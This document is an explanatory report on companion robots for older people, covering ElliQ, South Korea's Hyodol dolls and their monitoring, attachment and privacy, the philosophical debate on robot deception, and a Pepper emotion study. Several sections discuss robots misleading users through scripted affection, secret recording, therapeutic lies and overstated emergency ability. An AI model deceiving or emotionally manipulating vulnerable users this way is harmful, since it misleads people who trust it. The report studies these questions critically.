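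The company says ElliQ is not designed for people with severe cognitive impairment. New York's programme excludes people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias, while Maryland's Commission on Aging gave an ElliQ to Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow with early-onset Alzheimer's. Divelbiss told AARP that since getting it she exercises more, remembers her ten medications and has met new people. The Tokyo trial also excluded people with cognitive or physical impairments. Only four men finished it, so it can't show whether the service works for men.

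## Hyodol dolls in South Korea: company, monitoring and attachment

Hyodol, a soft talking doll that plays a seven-year-old grandchild, has reached far more older people in South Korea than the ElliQ programme has in New York. Its maker, also called Hyodol, says about 14,500 are in use, The Star reported in June 2026 (*In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*). The dolls keep older people company and send information about them to welfare workers. Many users become very fond of them. Depression scores improved in the main published study, but it had no control group. There is much less evidence on whether the dolls reliably bring help to someone in danger.

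### A grandchild with sensors

*7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reports that the first pilots began in 2019 in places including Seoul's Yeongdeungpo district, and that 185 local governments now supply the doll. Aju Daily reported about 7,000 users in July 2023, so the number of users has roughly doubled in three years.

Sensors in the doll's head, hands, ears and body respond to touch, while microphones and motion sensors pick up speech and activity. A user can pat its head to start an exchange, or press an ear or hand to choose songs, quizzes and exercises. In 2021 the doll had 7,000 scripted conversation scenarios, according to Asia Economy's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. Newer versions can also use ChatGPT to converse, which addresses a common complaint that the scripted doll couldn't keep a conversation going.

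The doll mixes its reminders with affection. *Local municipalities use AI robots to improve care for elderly* (Bahk, 2022) quotes one telling a 74-year-old woman to take her medicine after lunch and then hold its hands. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) also describes this request. Holding the doll's hands signals to the software that she has responded, but it can't confirm that she swallowed the right tablets.

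### How an alert reaches a person

The user triggers the simplest alert by holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds. The doll then sends an emergency message to the phone of a relative or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. The gesture is easy to remember, but users also hold the doll's hand to respond to medication reminders and show affection. Unless the software can distinguish these uses, an affectionate user could raise a false alarm every day. The alert also can't help a user who has fallen in the bathroom and can't reach the doll in the living room.

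A second alert covers people who can't call for help. Aju Daily reported in 2023 that the doll notifies the company's control centre if it detects no movement for 24 hours. If a woman falls at eight in the morning, outside the sensor's range, the notice goes out at eight the next morning, and someone still has to phone her, get no answer and send a person to the door. If she has gone to stay with her sister, the notice is a false alarm.

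An alert with a 24-hour limit is too slow for many strokes and falls. It makes more sense as a response to "lonely deaths", in which people die alone and nobody finds them for a long time, because it could prevent a body from lying undiscovered for weeks. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 of these deaths in 2024.

It is less clear what happens after a user makes a worrying remark. The doll asks about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medication twice a day. Software transcribes the answers, and a language model labels each one positive, neutral or negative. Relatives and welfare centres can see the monitoring data in an app. Care workers also receive reports about clients who may need help, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025). A worker then has to notice the report, judge how serious it is, and phone or visit.

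Each of these steps can fail. If someone says at two in the morning that she wants to die, getting help depends on the software recognising the remark as urgent and on someone being on duty to receive the alert. This matters a great deal in South Korea, which has the highest suicide rate among OECD countries. Nobody seems to have published how many emergencies the dolls miss, how many false alarms they raise, or how long a person takes to respond.

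### Flagging almost everyone

The closest published figures are on detecting depression. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 170 Hyodol users and tested it on another 45. They determined who was depressed using questionnaires and video interviews, some with a psychiatrist. The model missed one of the ten people who needed referral and two of the 33 who had at least some symptoms or risk.

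The model caught nine of the ten people who needed referral, but it also flagged 28 of the 35 who did not. Picking 37 of the 45 people at random, the same number the model flagged, would have caught about eight of the ten. A flag raised a person's chance of needing referral only from 22% to 24%.

The results for milder symptoms were slightly better, with the model wrongly flagging nine of the 12 people without symptoms. Those figures imply 40 flags in total, but the paper describes a single fixed model, which should have flagged the same people both times. The researchers think the threshold was too low for the 2025 group, in which 73% of people had symptoms, compared with 28% in the 2024 group. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more people with depression.

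Jung and colleagues sensibly propose that a flag should lead to a short phone call from the welfare centre, then a questionnaire if the call raises concern, and only then a clinical assessment. This would limit the harm from false alarms, but not the work. If the model flagged the same share of all 14,500 users, staff would have to make about 12,000 calls, not many fewer than if they phoned everyone.

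The model is even less suited to detecting a suicidal crisis, because it does not use what people say in free conversation. It uses how often they chat freely, pat the doll, eat meals and do quizzes, and what share of their check-in answers are positive. If a man told the doll while chatting that he wanted to die, the model would only count another conversation. The researchers list detecting suicide risk and sending timely alerts as future work. In the study, they asked about suicidal thoughts with a standard questionnaire and followed up by video.

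### Do users feel better?

*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 278 users in rural and other areas with little access to healthcare. They were 81 years old on average; 88.5% were women and 93% lived alone. They answered questionnaires when they got the doll and again about six months later. The table also shows the results for 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms.

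| Measure (range) | All 278 users | 14 diagnosed users |
|---|---|---|
| Geriatric Depression Scale, short form (0–15) | 6.7 → 5.1 | 9.3 → 8.1 |
| People scoring 10 or more on that scale | 92 → 51 | 9 → 6 |
| PHQ-9, another depression questionnaire (0–27) | 4.9 → 3.8 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (20–80) | 44.0 → 41.3 | 49.1 → 48.4 |
| Medication adherence (0–20, higher is better) | 11.2 → 12.2 | 11.1 → 12.2 |

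All the changes in the full group were statistically significant. The most striking was a 45% fall in the number of people at high risk of depression (a score of 10 or more). The odds ratio in the paper implies that about 60 people left this category and 19 entered it, so some people's scores worsened even with the doll.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the doll. Participants also received home care and video sessions that included counselling for depression. The first survey took place between December and March and the second between July and November, so some people may have felt better because winter was over. The study also included only people who had agreed to receive remote mental healthcare, some of whom may have started at a low point and improved anyway.

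Loneliness fell by 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 among the people given BOCCO emo in the Tokyo trial. A control group would be needed to tell how much of the 2.7-point fall was due to the doll.

None of the changes among the 14 diagnosed users was statistically significant, and one of their two depression scores got worse. The group is too small to prove that the doll fails in clinical depression, but a welfare centre has no good reason to offer it in place of treatment. The researchers suggest that the doll may suit people with mild symptoms better, and that others may need medication or additional care.

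Depression scores fell by 4.7 points among the 21 people who used the doll's free chat most and by 1.0 among the 22 who used it least. Chatting may have helped, but people may also have chatted more because their depression was lifting. No other measure of usage was significantly related to improvement.

The company has also run a study of about 1,230 older people living alone. The psychiatrist Park Jae-seop reported that the share at high risk of depression fell by 35.7% and the share at high risk of loneliness by 24.7%, according to The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026). These appear to be relative reductions. If a third of the users started at high risk of depression, as in the smaller study, the share would have fallen to about 21%. The article mentions no comparison group. The study is not fully independent of the smaller one, because Park works in the same hospital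 department and the company supported both.

Heavy use is not a reliable sign that someone is better off. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) reports on 12 people who talked regularly to a ChatGPT-based Hyodol for eight months. Four were older adults, four were men aged 57 to 63, and four had disabilities. The middle-aged men talked to it most, one about 20 times a day, but several were as lonely as before or lonelier at the end. Some of the older and disabled users improved modestly. The researchers suggest that closeness to a robot may make some people more aware of the relationships they lack. The men may also have talked to the doll more because they were getting lonelier, and a group of four is too small to show which explanation is right.

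### A child who needs her grandmother

Hyodol's chief executive, Kim Ji-hee, designed the character to depend on its user. She describes it as "a child who cannot survive without grandmother" in TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*. She reasons that many older Koreans spent their lives working to support their families and feel empty when nobody needs them any more. The doll therefore asks people to pat its head, hold its hand and, although it can't eat, share their snacks.

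Users often look after the doll, knitting it clothes and tucking it in at night. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties who had been homeless at times, told The Korea Herald that the doll's nagging about meals and medicine annoyed him at first. He now gets up earlier, goes for walks and sometimes takes the doll to the laundromat. Looking after something may give a person who lives alone a reason to keep to a routine.

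Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026), in *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, interviewed users who lived alone. The doll offered them warmth, conversation, mental stimulation and practical help, and supported their independence. But some users risked becoming too dependent on it, got frustrated, or worried about caring for it in return. Interviews like these can't establish how common such effects are.

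The same line from a doll can both please a user and make her feel guilty. One of the first scripts Kim Ji-hee wrote was a greeting for users who have just come home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll then asks her to take it along next time. A woman who returns to an empty flat may be delighted that someone seems to have missed her. But the more she feels needed, the more reason she has to feel guilty about leaving what seems like a child alone all day. She may start to worry about the doll while she is out, or go out less.

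The doll could sound pleased without sounding abandoned, for example by welcoming her home and asking whom she met. That would keep the greeting warm and make going out a good thing to talk about. The company could test this by randomly assigning users to the current greeting or the new one, then comparing how often they leave home and how lonely they feel. Lee and colleagues recommend letting users adjust how often the doll speaks and how emotional it sounds. That would help people who know what they want, but someone who already feels responsible for the doll may not want to make it less affectionate.

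Dependence on the doll can also affect relationships with other people. In the AFP report published by The Star, Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old with little contact with her daughter, says she prefers the doll to people because it never hurts her. She has been through depression and a difficult divorce, and the doll comforts her, but it could also make her less willing to risk a new friendship. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll to her, has seen it ease depression but worries that families may visit less if they think a device is looking after their parents.

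There is little evidence on how often relatives stay away because of the doll. Jung and Kim (2026) raise this concern in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, which discusses interviews with seven people who had lived with the doll for at least five months. But the selection of participants avoided people with family nearby, so the interviews can't show whether the doll kept relatives away. A better study would count relatives' visits and phone calls before and after the doll arrives.

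### Who hears what the doll hears

A doll that asks about pain and sadness every day collects unusually intimate information, and it doesn't need a camera to do so. The consent form in the depression-detection study covered voice recordings, location, daily routines, sleep, pain, mood, medication and contact details. The researchers' data also included how often people listened to Bible or Buddhist readings, which could reveal their religion.

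Several groups may have access to some of the information:

- Welfare workers can see health-related information on sleep, mood, meals and pain. Kim Ji-hee says that users consent to this beforehand.
- Relatives may see it too. The study of 278 users describes all monitoring data as shared with guardians and welfare centres, which is broader than Kim's description.
- The company uses voice recordings to train the chatbot. Kim says it uses them only internally.
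- Researchers can hear conversations in some studies. Lee and colleagues recorded more than 13,000 pieces of dialogue, and a researcher listened to the audio to correct the transcripts.

The participants in these studies agreed to take part, but someone who consents in April to having her conversations recorded may not be thinking of that in October, when she tells the doll about a quarrel with her son. The son hasn't consented, and neither has a neighbour who visits for coffee. If the doll sends free conversation to an outside company's language model, that company also handles the text.

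A user who lives alone can in principle refuse the recordings and reports, but the doll often comes free from the welfare centre that arranges her other help, so she may worry about seeming ungrateful or losing a visit. Someone with dementia may not understand the request for consent. Kang (2023), in *A study on community care using AI technology*, argues that AI care services need to protect users' privacy and their right to decide for themselves. A good start for Hyodol would be to let people keep the songs and reminders while turning off the recordings and reports, and to tell them plainly that refusing won't affect their other care. The drawback is that the welfare centre would know less about the people who refused, some of whom might be at high risk.

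In Lee, Yun and Park's *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (2024), 24 older immigrants in the United States chose to keep the doll and 11 chose to return it. Both groups found it about equally warm and competent, but those who kept it had a more intimate relationship with it, which suggests that finding a robot pleasant is not enough to make someone want to live with it.

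It is unclear what happens to a user's recordings when she dies. Her children might treasure her voice, or hear complaints about themselves that she never meant them to hear. Deleting the files may not remove what a chatbot has already learned from them. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is working with older people to study what should happen to companion robots and their data after the user dies. "We don't know the answers," Xie says in Sweatman's *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (2026). For now, welfare centres could ask each user at the start whether to delete her recordings when she dies or give them to someone she names.

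### When the doll goes away

When Hyodol user Kim Choong-ki's doll broke down, it was away for a month. "I felt so empty," he told The Korea Herald. "I just waited for it to come back." Another user, Jin Deok-soon, whose daughter had recently died, couldn't bear to return her Hyodol after a three-month trial. She calls it her friend and sometimes tells it about her sorrows.

Both cases come from a newspaper, and nobody seems to have measured how common such distress is or how long it lasts. But it is a predictable result of giving lonely people a doll that says it loves and needs them. A three-month trial may be a cheap way for a welfare centre to find out who likes the doll, but its end is likely to be most painful for the people who benefited most.

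Research projects create the same problem. Lee and colleagues chose people who talked to the doll regularly, and one older participant's group used phrases such as "I feel lonely without you". After eight months the team collected the robots and interviewed the participants. The team last measured loneliness in the eighth month, so the scores don't show how people felt a few weeks later. Follow-up calls like those in the CARESSES trial would have helped the team find out.

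Welfare centres could reduce the harm by lending spare dolls during repairs, telling people at the start how long a loan will last, and letting those who have become attached keep the doll. A spare may not fully replace a doll that someone has dressed and named, but it could at least continue the reminders. Any alerts also stop while a doll is away for repair, so someone at risk needs a daily phone call until it returns.

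A company failure would be harder to manage. Official support for Pepper became uncertain after Aldebaran's liquidation. Similarly, a doll that relies on online services for conversation could stop talking if its maker closed. This could affect thousands of people in the same week, many of them living alone. Local governments that rent the dolls could require the company to give several months' notice and keep the basic scripts and reminders working without its servers.

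## Is a companion robot a deception?

A Hyodol doll may tell its user that it waited for her all day, but it can't wait for anyone as a grandchild can. Critics of companion robots think that comforting people this way is deceptive and wrongs them even if they feel better. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) makes the best-known case for this view. The argument is fairly strong when someone really believes that a robot is alive or loves them. It is much weaker when users know the robot is a machine, and it doesn't cover two more dangerous kinds of deception: robots that record people without their knowledge and robots that seem more capable than they are.

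### The argument in four steps

Robert Sparrow first made the argument about robot pets, in *The march of the robot dogs* (2002). The 2006 version extends it to aged care and runs roughly as follows:

1. People feel cared for by a robot because they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about them.
2. That belief is false.
3. Being comforted by a false belief of this kind is bad for a person, even if it makes her happier.
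4. So it is wrong to supply a robot for that purpose.

The second step depends on the view that robots can only simulate affection. The Sparrows doubt that this will change, partly because an entity that can't suffer or die can't respond properly to the grief of someone who can. If robots came to feel real affection, the Sparrows would presumably see nothing wrong with people choosing their company.

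They give two reasons for the third step. One is that people have a duty to see the world as it is, though they consider breaching it only a minor moral failure. The more important reason is that people want to have friends, not just to believe they do. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give you a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. Likewise, a doll that says it waited for a widow doesn't fulfil her wish for somebody to care whether she comes home.

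For the fourth step, they appeal to Kant's principle that we should respect people as ends in themselves. Someone who deceives a person to make her happy is still manipulating her.

### Comfort without a false belief

The first step is the easiest to attack, because people can enjoy a pretence without believing it. Readers grieve for characters in novels, for example. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions machines create to stage magic, in which the audience helps to produce the illusion and may know that it is a trick. Similarly, a woman may knit clothes for her Hyodol without believing that it feels the cold.

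The Sparrows allow for unconscious beliefs, so they could reply that someone who says "it's only a machine" may still react to it as if it cared. This is plausible, but it makes the first step almost impossible to test, because any comfort would count as evidence of a hidden delusion. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* describes a rival explanation from Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, that a friendly face or voice triggers an emotional reaction directly, with no belief involved. For example, someone can flinch at a film monster without believing it is real.

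The Sparrows also accept that people may enjoy a robot without any delusion, but they think this pleasure is slight, like that of an interesting view from the window. They are right that a view is a poor substitute for company, but a good view matters a lot to someone who spends the day in bed, and nobody thinks it unethical to provide one. Their objection here is that the robot does people little good, which trials can check, rather than that it deceives them.

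In the Queensland trial of PARO, the robot seal, most of the apparent reduction in agitation also occurred with the electronics switched off, so some of the comfort may not depend on the robot seeming to have feelings. This isn't conclusive, because people with severe dementia sometimes mistake even a motionless doll for a baby, and some may have thought the switched-off seal was alive.

### Could the belief be true, or harmless?

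Danaher disputes the second step with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. A person knows their own feelings directly, but their partner can only judge them from what that person says and does. Danaher thinks we should judge robots the same way, so if a robot consistently shows the full range of behaviour we expect from a person who cares about someone, we should treat its affection as genuine. This is a claim about what counts as good evidence of feelings, and it leaves open what feelings ultimately are. He quotes Sherry Turkle, a prominent critic of companion robots, who holds instead that "simulated love is never love".

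One problem with Danaher's theory is that we often know where a robot's behaviour came from. Before the doll had met any of its users, Hyodol's chief executive wrote its line about waiting all day, and it would say the same thing to anyone who patted its head. When we can explain a sentence this well, it is poor evidence of a feeling. Many current robots also fail Danaher's own test. In one study, Pepper responded to any unhappy memory by saying "Sorry to hear that" and going on with its lecture, which would not seem very caring in a friend.

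The third step is harder to judge because Nozick's machine replaces a person's whole life, while a doll takes up part of an evening. The doll leaves the widow's wish for real company unfulfilled, but it was unfulfilled before the doll arrived. To show that the doll makes her worse off, the Sparrows need to show that it makes real company less likely, for example because she stops looking for friends or her family visits less. They expect care providers to use robots to replace human contact, but the evidence so far on whether this happens, such as the four-week Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, is thin.

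### Deception that nobody intended

The designers of PARO can reasonably say that they never meant anyone to think it was a real seal. For some philosophers, this is enough to show that they deceived no one. According to *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020), Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count something as deception only if it intentionally creates a false belief, such as the belief that a robot is a real animal. Sorell and Draper also think that deception by a robot is wrong only if it serves the deceiver's interests.

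The Sharkeys disagree and focus on the person left with the false belief. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly, which they could safely eat, because it looks like the inedible monarch. The butterfly has no intentions, but the birds still make a mistake. Doll therapy is a closer example. Manufacturers made the dolls for children, but many people with dementia take theirs for a real baby. Some try to feed it, or give up their own bed so it can sleep well.

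The Sharkeys would judge such deception by its likely effects, and they don't conclude that all of it is wrong. A person who thinks a robot is her friend may neglect her relatives, follow its bad advice, or tell it things she wouldn't want anyone else to know. The people who make and sell the robot share the blame if they should have foreseen the harm.

Judging a companion robot by its effects is better than judging it by its maker's intentions, since a company can nearly always say that it only meant to comfort people. But this test can't be applied until somebody has measured the effects, and companies have little reason to look for bad ones. The Sharkeys therefore want manufacturers to bear the burden of proof, as with medicines. A company would have to show that its robot benefits vulnerable people before selling it for their care.

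### Three kinds of robot deception

Danaher separates three things a robot might mislead people about. The care examples in the table are illustrations, except the hidden camera, which he takes from other researchers.

| Danaher's term | What misleads people | Example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state deception | A claim about the world | The robot says that a dead parent will visit tomorrow | The rules for humans apply |
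| Superficial state deception | A sign of a feeling or ability that the robot lacks | "I missed you" | Usually not deception at all |
| Hidden state deception | Concealment of an ability that the robot has | The robot looks away while a hidden camera keeps recording | Often a betrayal |

He uses the word "betrayal" because people expect loyalty from friends and family that they don't expect from a shop. A companion robot encourages people to trust it as they would a friend. He thinks this makes it worse for the robot to secretly record them for someone else's benefit than for an ordinary device to do something similar.

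Danaher admits the irony that his argument works only for people who accept that a robot's friendly behaviour can create a real bond, which many critics of deceptive robots deny. But we can object to the hidden camera without settling whether such a bond is possible, because the company betrayed the user by selling her a companion and using it to spy on her. Danaher comes close to this view when he suggests that manufacturers might owe users the kind of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients.

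The public also seems to distinguish between these types. In a study led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, acceptance depended on the kind of lie (AIhub, *Will humans accept robots that can lie*, 2024). But the study set each type in a different workplace (medical, cleaning or retail), so people may have been reacting partly to the setting.

### A seal that seems alive

Suppose a woman with dementia strokes PARO and asks whether it has had its dinner. She wrongly believes it is alive, so the Sparrows' first two steps seem to hold. It is less clear that she is worse off. She may well want a real animal to look after, but correcting her won't give her one. The Sharkeys would want to know whether she lies awake worrying that it is hungry, or ignores her visitors. Danaher says that people can correct a misleading first impression by observing more of the robot's behaviour, but she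 may be unable to do that, so his theory offers little help here.

Carers already face this problem without robots. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses "therapeutic lies", which carers tell to people with dementia. If someone asks where their dead mother is, a carer may say she will come tomorrow, because the truth could mean breaking the news of her death again. Carers also use such lies to avoid aggression, to get people to take medication, and to spend less time on explanations. Spending less time on explanations helps the carer at least as much as the resident, so calling a lie therapeutic doesn't settle whether it is justified.

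Danaher thinks that if a human would be right to deceive someone about the world, it isn't clear why a robot should have to meet a different standard. But a nurse can see whether her lie has calmed the resident, and may know that he is more lucid in the mornings. She can also explain the lie to his daughter. A robot may mishear the resident's question, and it could repeat the same lie to everyone in the building many times a day. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* asks whether good intentions are enough to justify giving a robot the ability to deceive, and notes that researchers had no guidelines on this.

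A cautious rule would forbid care robots from inventing facts, even kind ones. If someone asks for his dead mother, the robot could ask what she was like, and call a member of staff if he stays upset. The rule would still allow PARO, a robotic seal that makes seal noises and asserts nothing. Staff could let a user enjoy the seal without insisting that it is alive, and tell her the truth if she sincerely asks.

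### "I missed you"

The Sharkeys cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that a machine that says "I love you" is necessarily deceptive because it has no such feeling, even if its designers foresaw the false belief but didn't intend it. Danaher denies that the words are deceptive merely because a robot says them. But a robot fails his test of consistency if it says it waited all day whether its user was out for ten minutes or ten days. So on either view, that scripted line misleads a user who takes it literally.

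Many users probably don't take what a companion robot says literally. A woman who laughs when her robot doll complains about being left alone may not believe that it is lonely. But one who stays at home for the doll's sake has taken the complaint literally enough to harm herself, so a welfare centre should find out how each person reacts to a very affectionate robot before leaving one with them.

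### Grieving for something you know is a machine

Kim Choong-ki, a Hyodol user, said he felt empty during the month his doll was away for repair. He presumably knew it was a machine, since he was waiting for someone to mend it. Grief like his isn't good evidence of a false belief, because people also grieve for houses they have had to sell, and they don't think those houses loved them.

He had lost a real voice in the room and a real daily routine, and losing them would have hurt even if nobody had ever told him anything untrue. This explains his hurt more simply than an unconscious belief, which the Sparrows could again suggest.

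### A person behind the robot

When a hidden person operates the robot, the user mistakes a person for a machine, which is the reverse of the usual problem. The second step of the Sparrows' argument may then fail, because the operator may really care about the user. Yet many people would mind this much more than a doll's scripted greeting. A user may have told the robot about her incontinence or her son's debts because she thought nobody would hear.

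This is close to Danaher's hidden state deception. He usefully asks whose motives a robot's signals really serve, and names the question after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters for a more handsome man and the woman who receives them falls in love without knowing who wrote them.

This case, unlike that of the seal, is easy to remedy by telling the user that a person is operating the robot. Participants in the Tokyo trial apparently knew that people wrote BOCCO emo's replies, so they could decide what to share. Researchers who need to hide an operator could at least tell participants afterwards and offer to delete the recordings.

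### An experiment with Pepper's emotions

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot that shows emotions deceives older people or makes them more attached to it. Pepper gave short talks on the Seven Wonders of the World at two retirement villages. Each participant had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. In one version, Pepper spoke faster and higher, raised its chin and made larger gestures when it was meant to be happy, and did the opposite when it was meant to be sad. The other version stayed neutral. Ten people had four sessions with each version, and four people had only the neutral one. Pepper's words were programmed in advance, but an experimenter out of the participants' sight prompted it to move on at the right moments.

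The researchers inferred deception from standard questionnaires rather than asking people outright whether they believed that Pepper had feelings. They reasoned that people who saw the emotional robot as more intelligent or more of a social being might have been deceived by it. A later paper by the team quotes one of the items: "Sometimes the robot seems to have real feelings". Someone could agree with that about a cartoon character without believing the character has feelings. These questionnaires therefore measure how the robot seems to people, while the Sparrows' argument is about what people believe.

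The ten people who had met the emotional version rated Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did (p = .046). This was the only significant difference between the groups across the 13 measures in the main analysis. With 13 independent tests, there would be about a 49% chance of at least one such result even if the emotions had no effect. The ten had met both versions, which allows a more direct comparison, and their ratings of the two didn't differ significantly on any measure. So there is little sign that the emotions deceived anyone, though such a small study could easily have missed a real effect.

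To measure attachment, the researchers adapted a questionnaire about products, with statements such as "I have a bond with Pepper". Most people scored low or medium, and the scores didn't change significantly over time. Two people scored high at the first measurement, after four sessions, and stayed high, averaging about 4.1 out of 5. Both had met the emotional version, but so had ten of the 14 participants. Even if the version made no difference, there was about an even chance that both would come from that group.

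In the final interviews, the experimenter explained what emotional deception meant and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Only three of the 14 participants said yes, including the two most attached to the robot. All three thought the deception was acceptable, because without it Pepper would have been too much like a machine. This hints that attachment does not depend on being fooled, since otherwise we would expect the most attached people to be the least likely to call the robot deceptive. But the evidence is only two people, who answered after hearing the researchers' definition.

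Four participants said they would miss Pepper, although the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 36%, which would be five. Half of those who would miss it had scored low on attachment. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that they may have been thinking of the whole experience, not only the robot.

These participants were also not the people critics worry about most. Thirteen were married or in a relationship and said they weren't lonely, and the researchers excluded two others who had scored poorly on a cognitive test. People are also less likely to grow attached to a robot that lectures on the Great Wall of China than to one that asks for a cuddle.

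A follow-up paper, *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions* (van Maris, Zook et al., 2021), explains that the video recordings couldn't be used to answer the question. People laughed because they had badly misjudged the length of the Great Wall, which had nothing to do with Pepper's emotions. The researchers conclude that adequate tools for measuring the ethical effects of long-term use don't seem to exist, and they ask whether anyone should keep developing social robots without them. That seems premature, since researchers could still try simple questions, such as asking users whether Pepper would mind if they never came back, and why they think so.

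### What older people and carers accept

For *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025), Wangmo, Tian and colleagues interviewed 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland about wearable devices, home sensors and the robot Pepper. Deception came up only in connection with Pepper, especially when the interviewers suggested giving it a family member's voice. "If it's the son, then it's the son," one older person objected. A relative didn't want his father to feel that the robot was him.

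One professional carer was once stuck at work while her own mother, who had dementia, raged in the background of a phone call. She said she would have been glad to send a Pepper robot that spoke with her voice. This would be a therapeutic lie told by a robot, and she had a good reason to want it. But once the robot had her voice, she could just as easily use it on an ordinary afternoon when she didn't feel like visiting.

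A second paper adds interviews from French-speaking Switzerland, for a total of 116 people (Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues, *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, 2026). Many interviewees were more willing to have a robot that fetched water or did housework than one that acted as a companion. Some would accept Pepper as a second-best option if there were too few people to provide care. Others thought it might suit someone else, such as a person who was lonely. One older person, asked about receiving a Pepper as a gift, would pass it on to someone with dementia, who would probably be more likely to misunderstand what it was.

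Most of the interviewees had seen Pepper only in a video, and they might feel differently after living with a robot for a month. The Sparrows proposed a more demanding test, a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and critics at length, then vote on realistic alternatives, including shorter visits from a human carer. The Sparrows warned against asking people to choose between a robot and nobody. The Swiss participants had more or less this choice in mind when they called Pepper a second-best option, so their answers don't show that they would choose a robot over a short human visit.

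### Would it help to keep saying "I am a machine"?

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has suggested a law requiring robots to remind users continually that they are machines without emotions. The Sharkeys doubt that this would prevent attachment and worry that it would spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet. Neither side cites an experiment that tested such reminders.

The indirect evidence suggests that reminders would do more to correct beliefs than to reduce attachment. The Sharkeys cite research in which people became attached to robot vacuum cleaners and remote-controlled bomb disposal robots, though they can hardly have been confused about what these machines were. Pepper's two most attached users could also recognise its emotions as deceptive. A reminder may well help someone who thinks her doll is lonely without her, but it probably won't help someone who will grieve when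 the doll breaks.

Repeating the message can also annoy or upset users. Some of the younger people who tested the Ghent Pepper disliked it when the robot broke off to say that it was an AI. A person with dementia may soon forget the reminder and find it upsetting each time she hears it. For most other users, a clear explanation at the start and a truthful answer whenever they ask would probably achieve most of the benefit. The law may require more than this, whether or not it works better.

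The disclosure "I am a machine" is also not very informative. A user may know this and still not know that her doll sends reports to a welfare centre, or that it can't detect a fall in the bathroom. It would be more useful to tell her what the robot records, who can see those records, and what it can't detect.

A trial of reminders would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same robot and the same initial explanation, then randomly assign half to hear a short reminder every week. After three months, they could ask participants what they believed about the robot and, separately, how much they would miss it. If the reminders changed beliefs but not attachment, they would answer the Sparrows' objection without taking away whatever comfort the robot gives.

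### When nobody wrote the words

In 2006 the Sparrows wrote that no robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. That is no longer true, since at least one ElliQ user still talks to his robot every day after about four years. In his later paper *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow accepts that pessimistic predictions about what robots can do may be wrong.

Large language models make the first step of the argument more plausible. A robot that remembers a woman's cat and asks a sensible question about it gives her more reason to think it cares than one that repeats a script. It also comes closer to Danaher's standard of consistent and complete behaviour. But there is a new reason to treat its words as weak evidence of feeling. Such models learn from text in which people often tell each other "I missed you", so a model could produce that sentence whether or not it felt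 anything.

LLMs also make it harder to judge deception by intention, because nobody writes their individual sentences, whereas the person who wrote Hyodol's scripted greeting could explain what she meant by it. The Sharkeys' test still works for LLMs, because a developer who tells a model to play an affectionate grandchild should foresee that it will say "I love you" and that some users will believe it.

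An LLM robot can answer questions about itself honestly when a scripted doll can't. If a user asks her doll whether it really missed her, its script probably has no suitable answer. An LLM could tell her kindly that it is a program and doesn't wait for her while she is out, then ask how her day went. Developers would have to choose this behaviour and test it, and some may worry that it would make their product less appealing.

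Wangmo and colleagues (2025) are more immediately concerned that people will overestimate what a device can do, and think adding LLMs to social robots may make this worse. They are probably right. A robot that chats fluently about a woman's late husband sounds as if it would also know what to do in an emergency. If she tells it that her chest hurts and it replies with warm concern, she may think she has alerted someone. Unless the robot has reached a person, it needs to say plainly that nobody else has heard her and that she should call an ambulance.

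## What robots do to the work of care staff

Care homes try robots partly because they are short of staff, but the robots also need looking after. The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese nursing home try Pepper, PARO and a lifting robot, and found that they gave the staff more to do. But economists have found that robots help Japanese nursing homes keep their staff. Both findings can be right, because most of the robots in the economists' data monitor or lift people and very few talk to them.

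### Three robots in one nursing home

Wright spent seven months at the home, which he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Nearly all the residents had dementia or a serious physical disability. The home ran six-week trials of the robots, according to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's 2023 book about this research.

Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's list of the chores involved in using the robots. Staff had to move, start, operate, clean and put away the robots. They also had to explain the robots to residents repeatedly and watch the machines constantly while they were in use.

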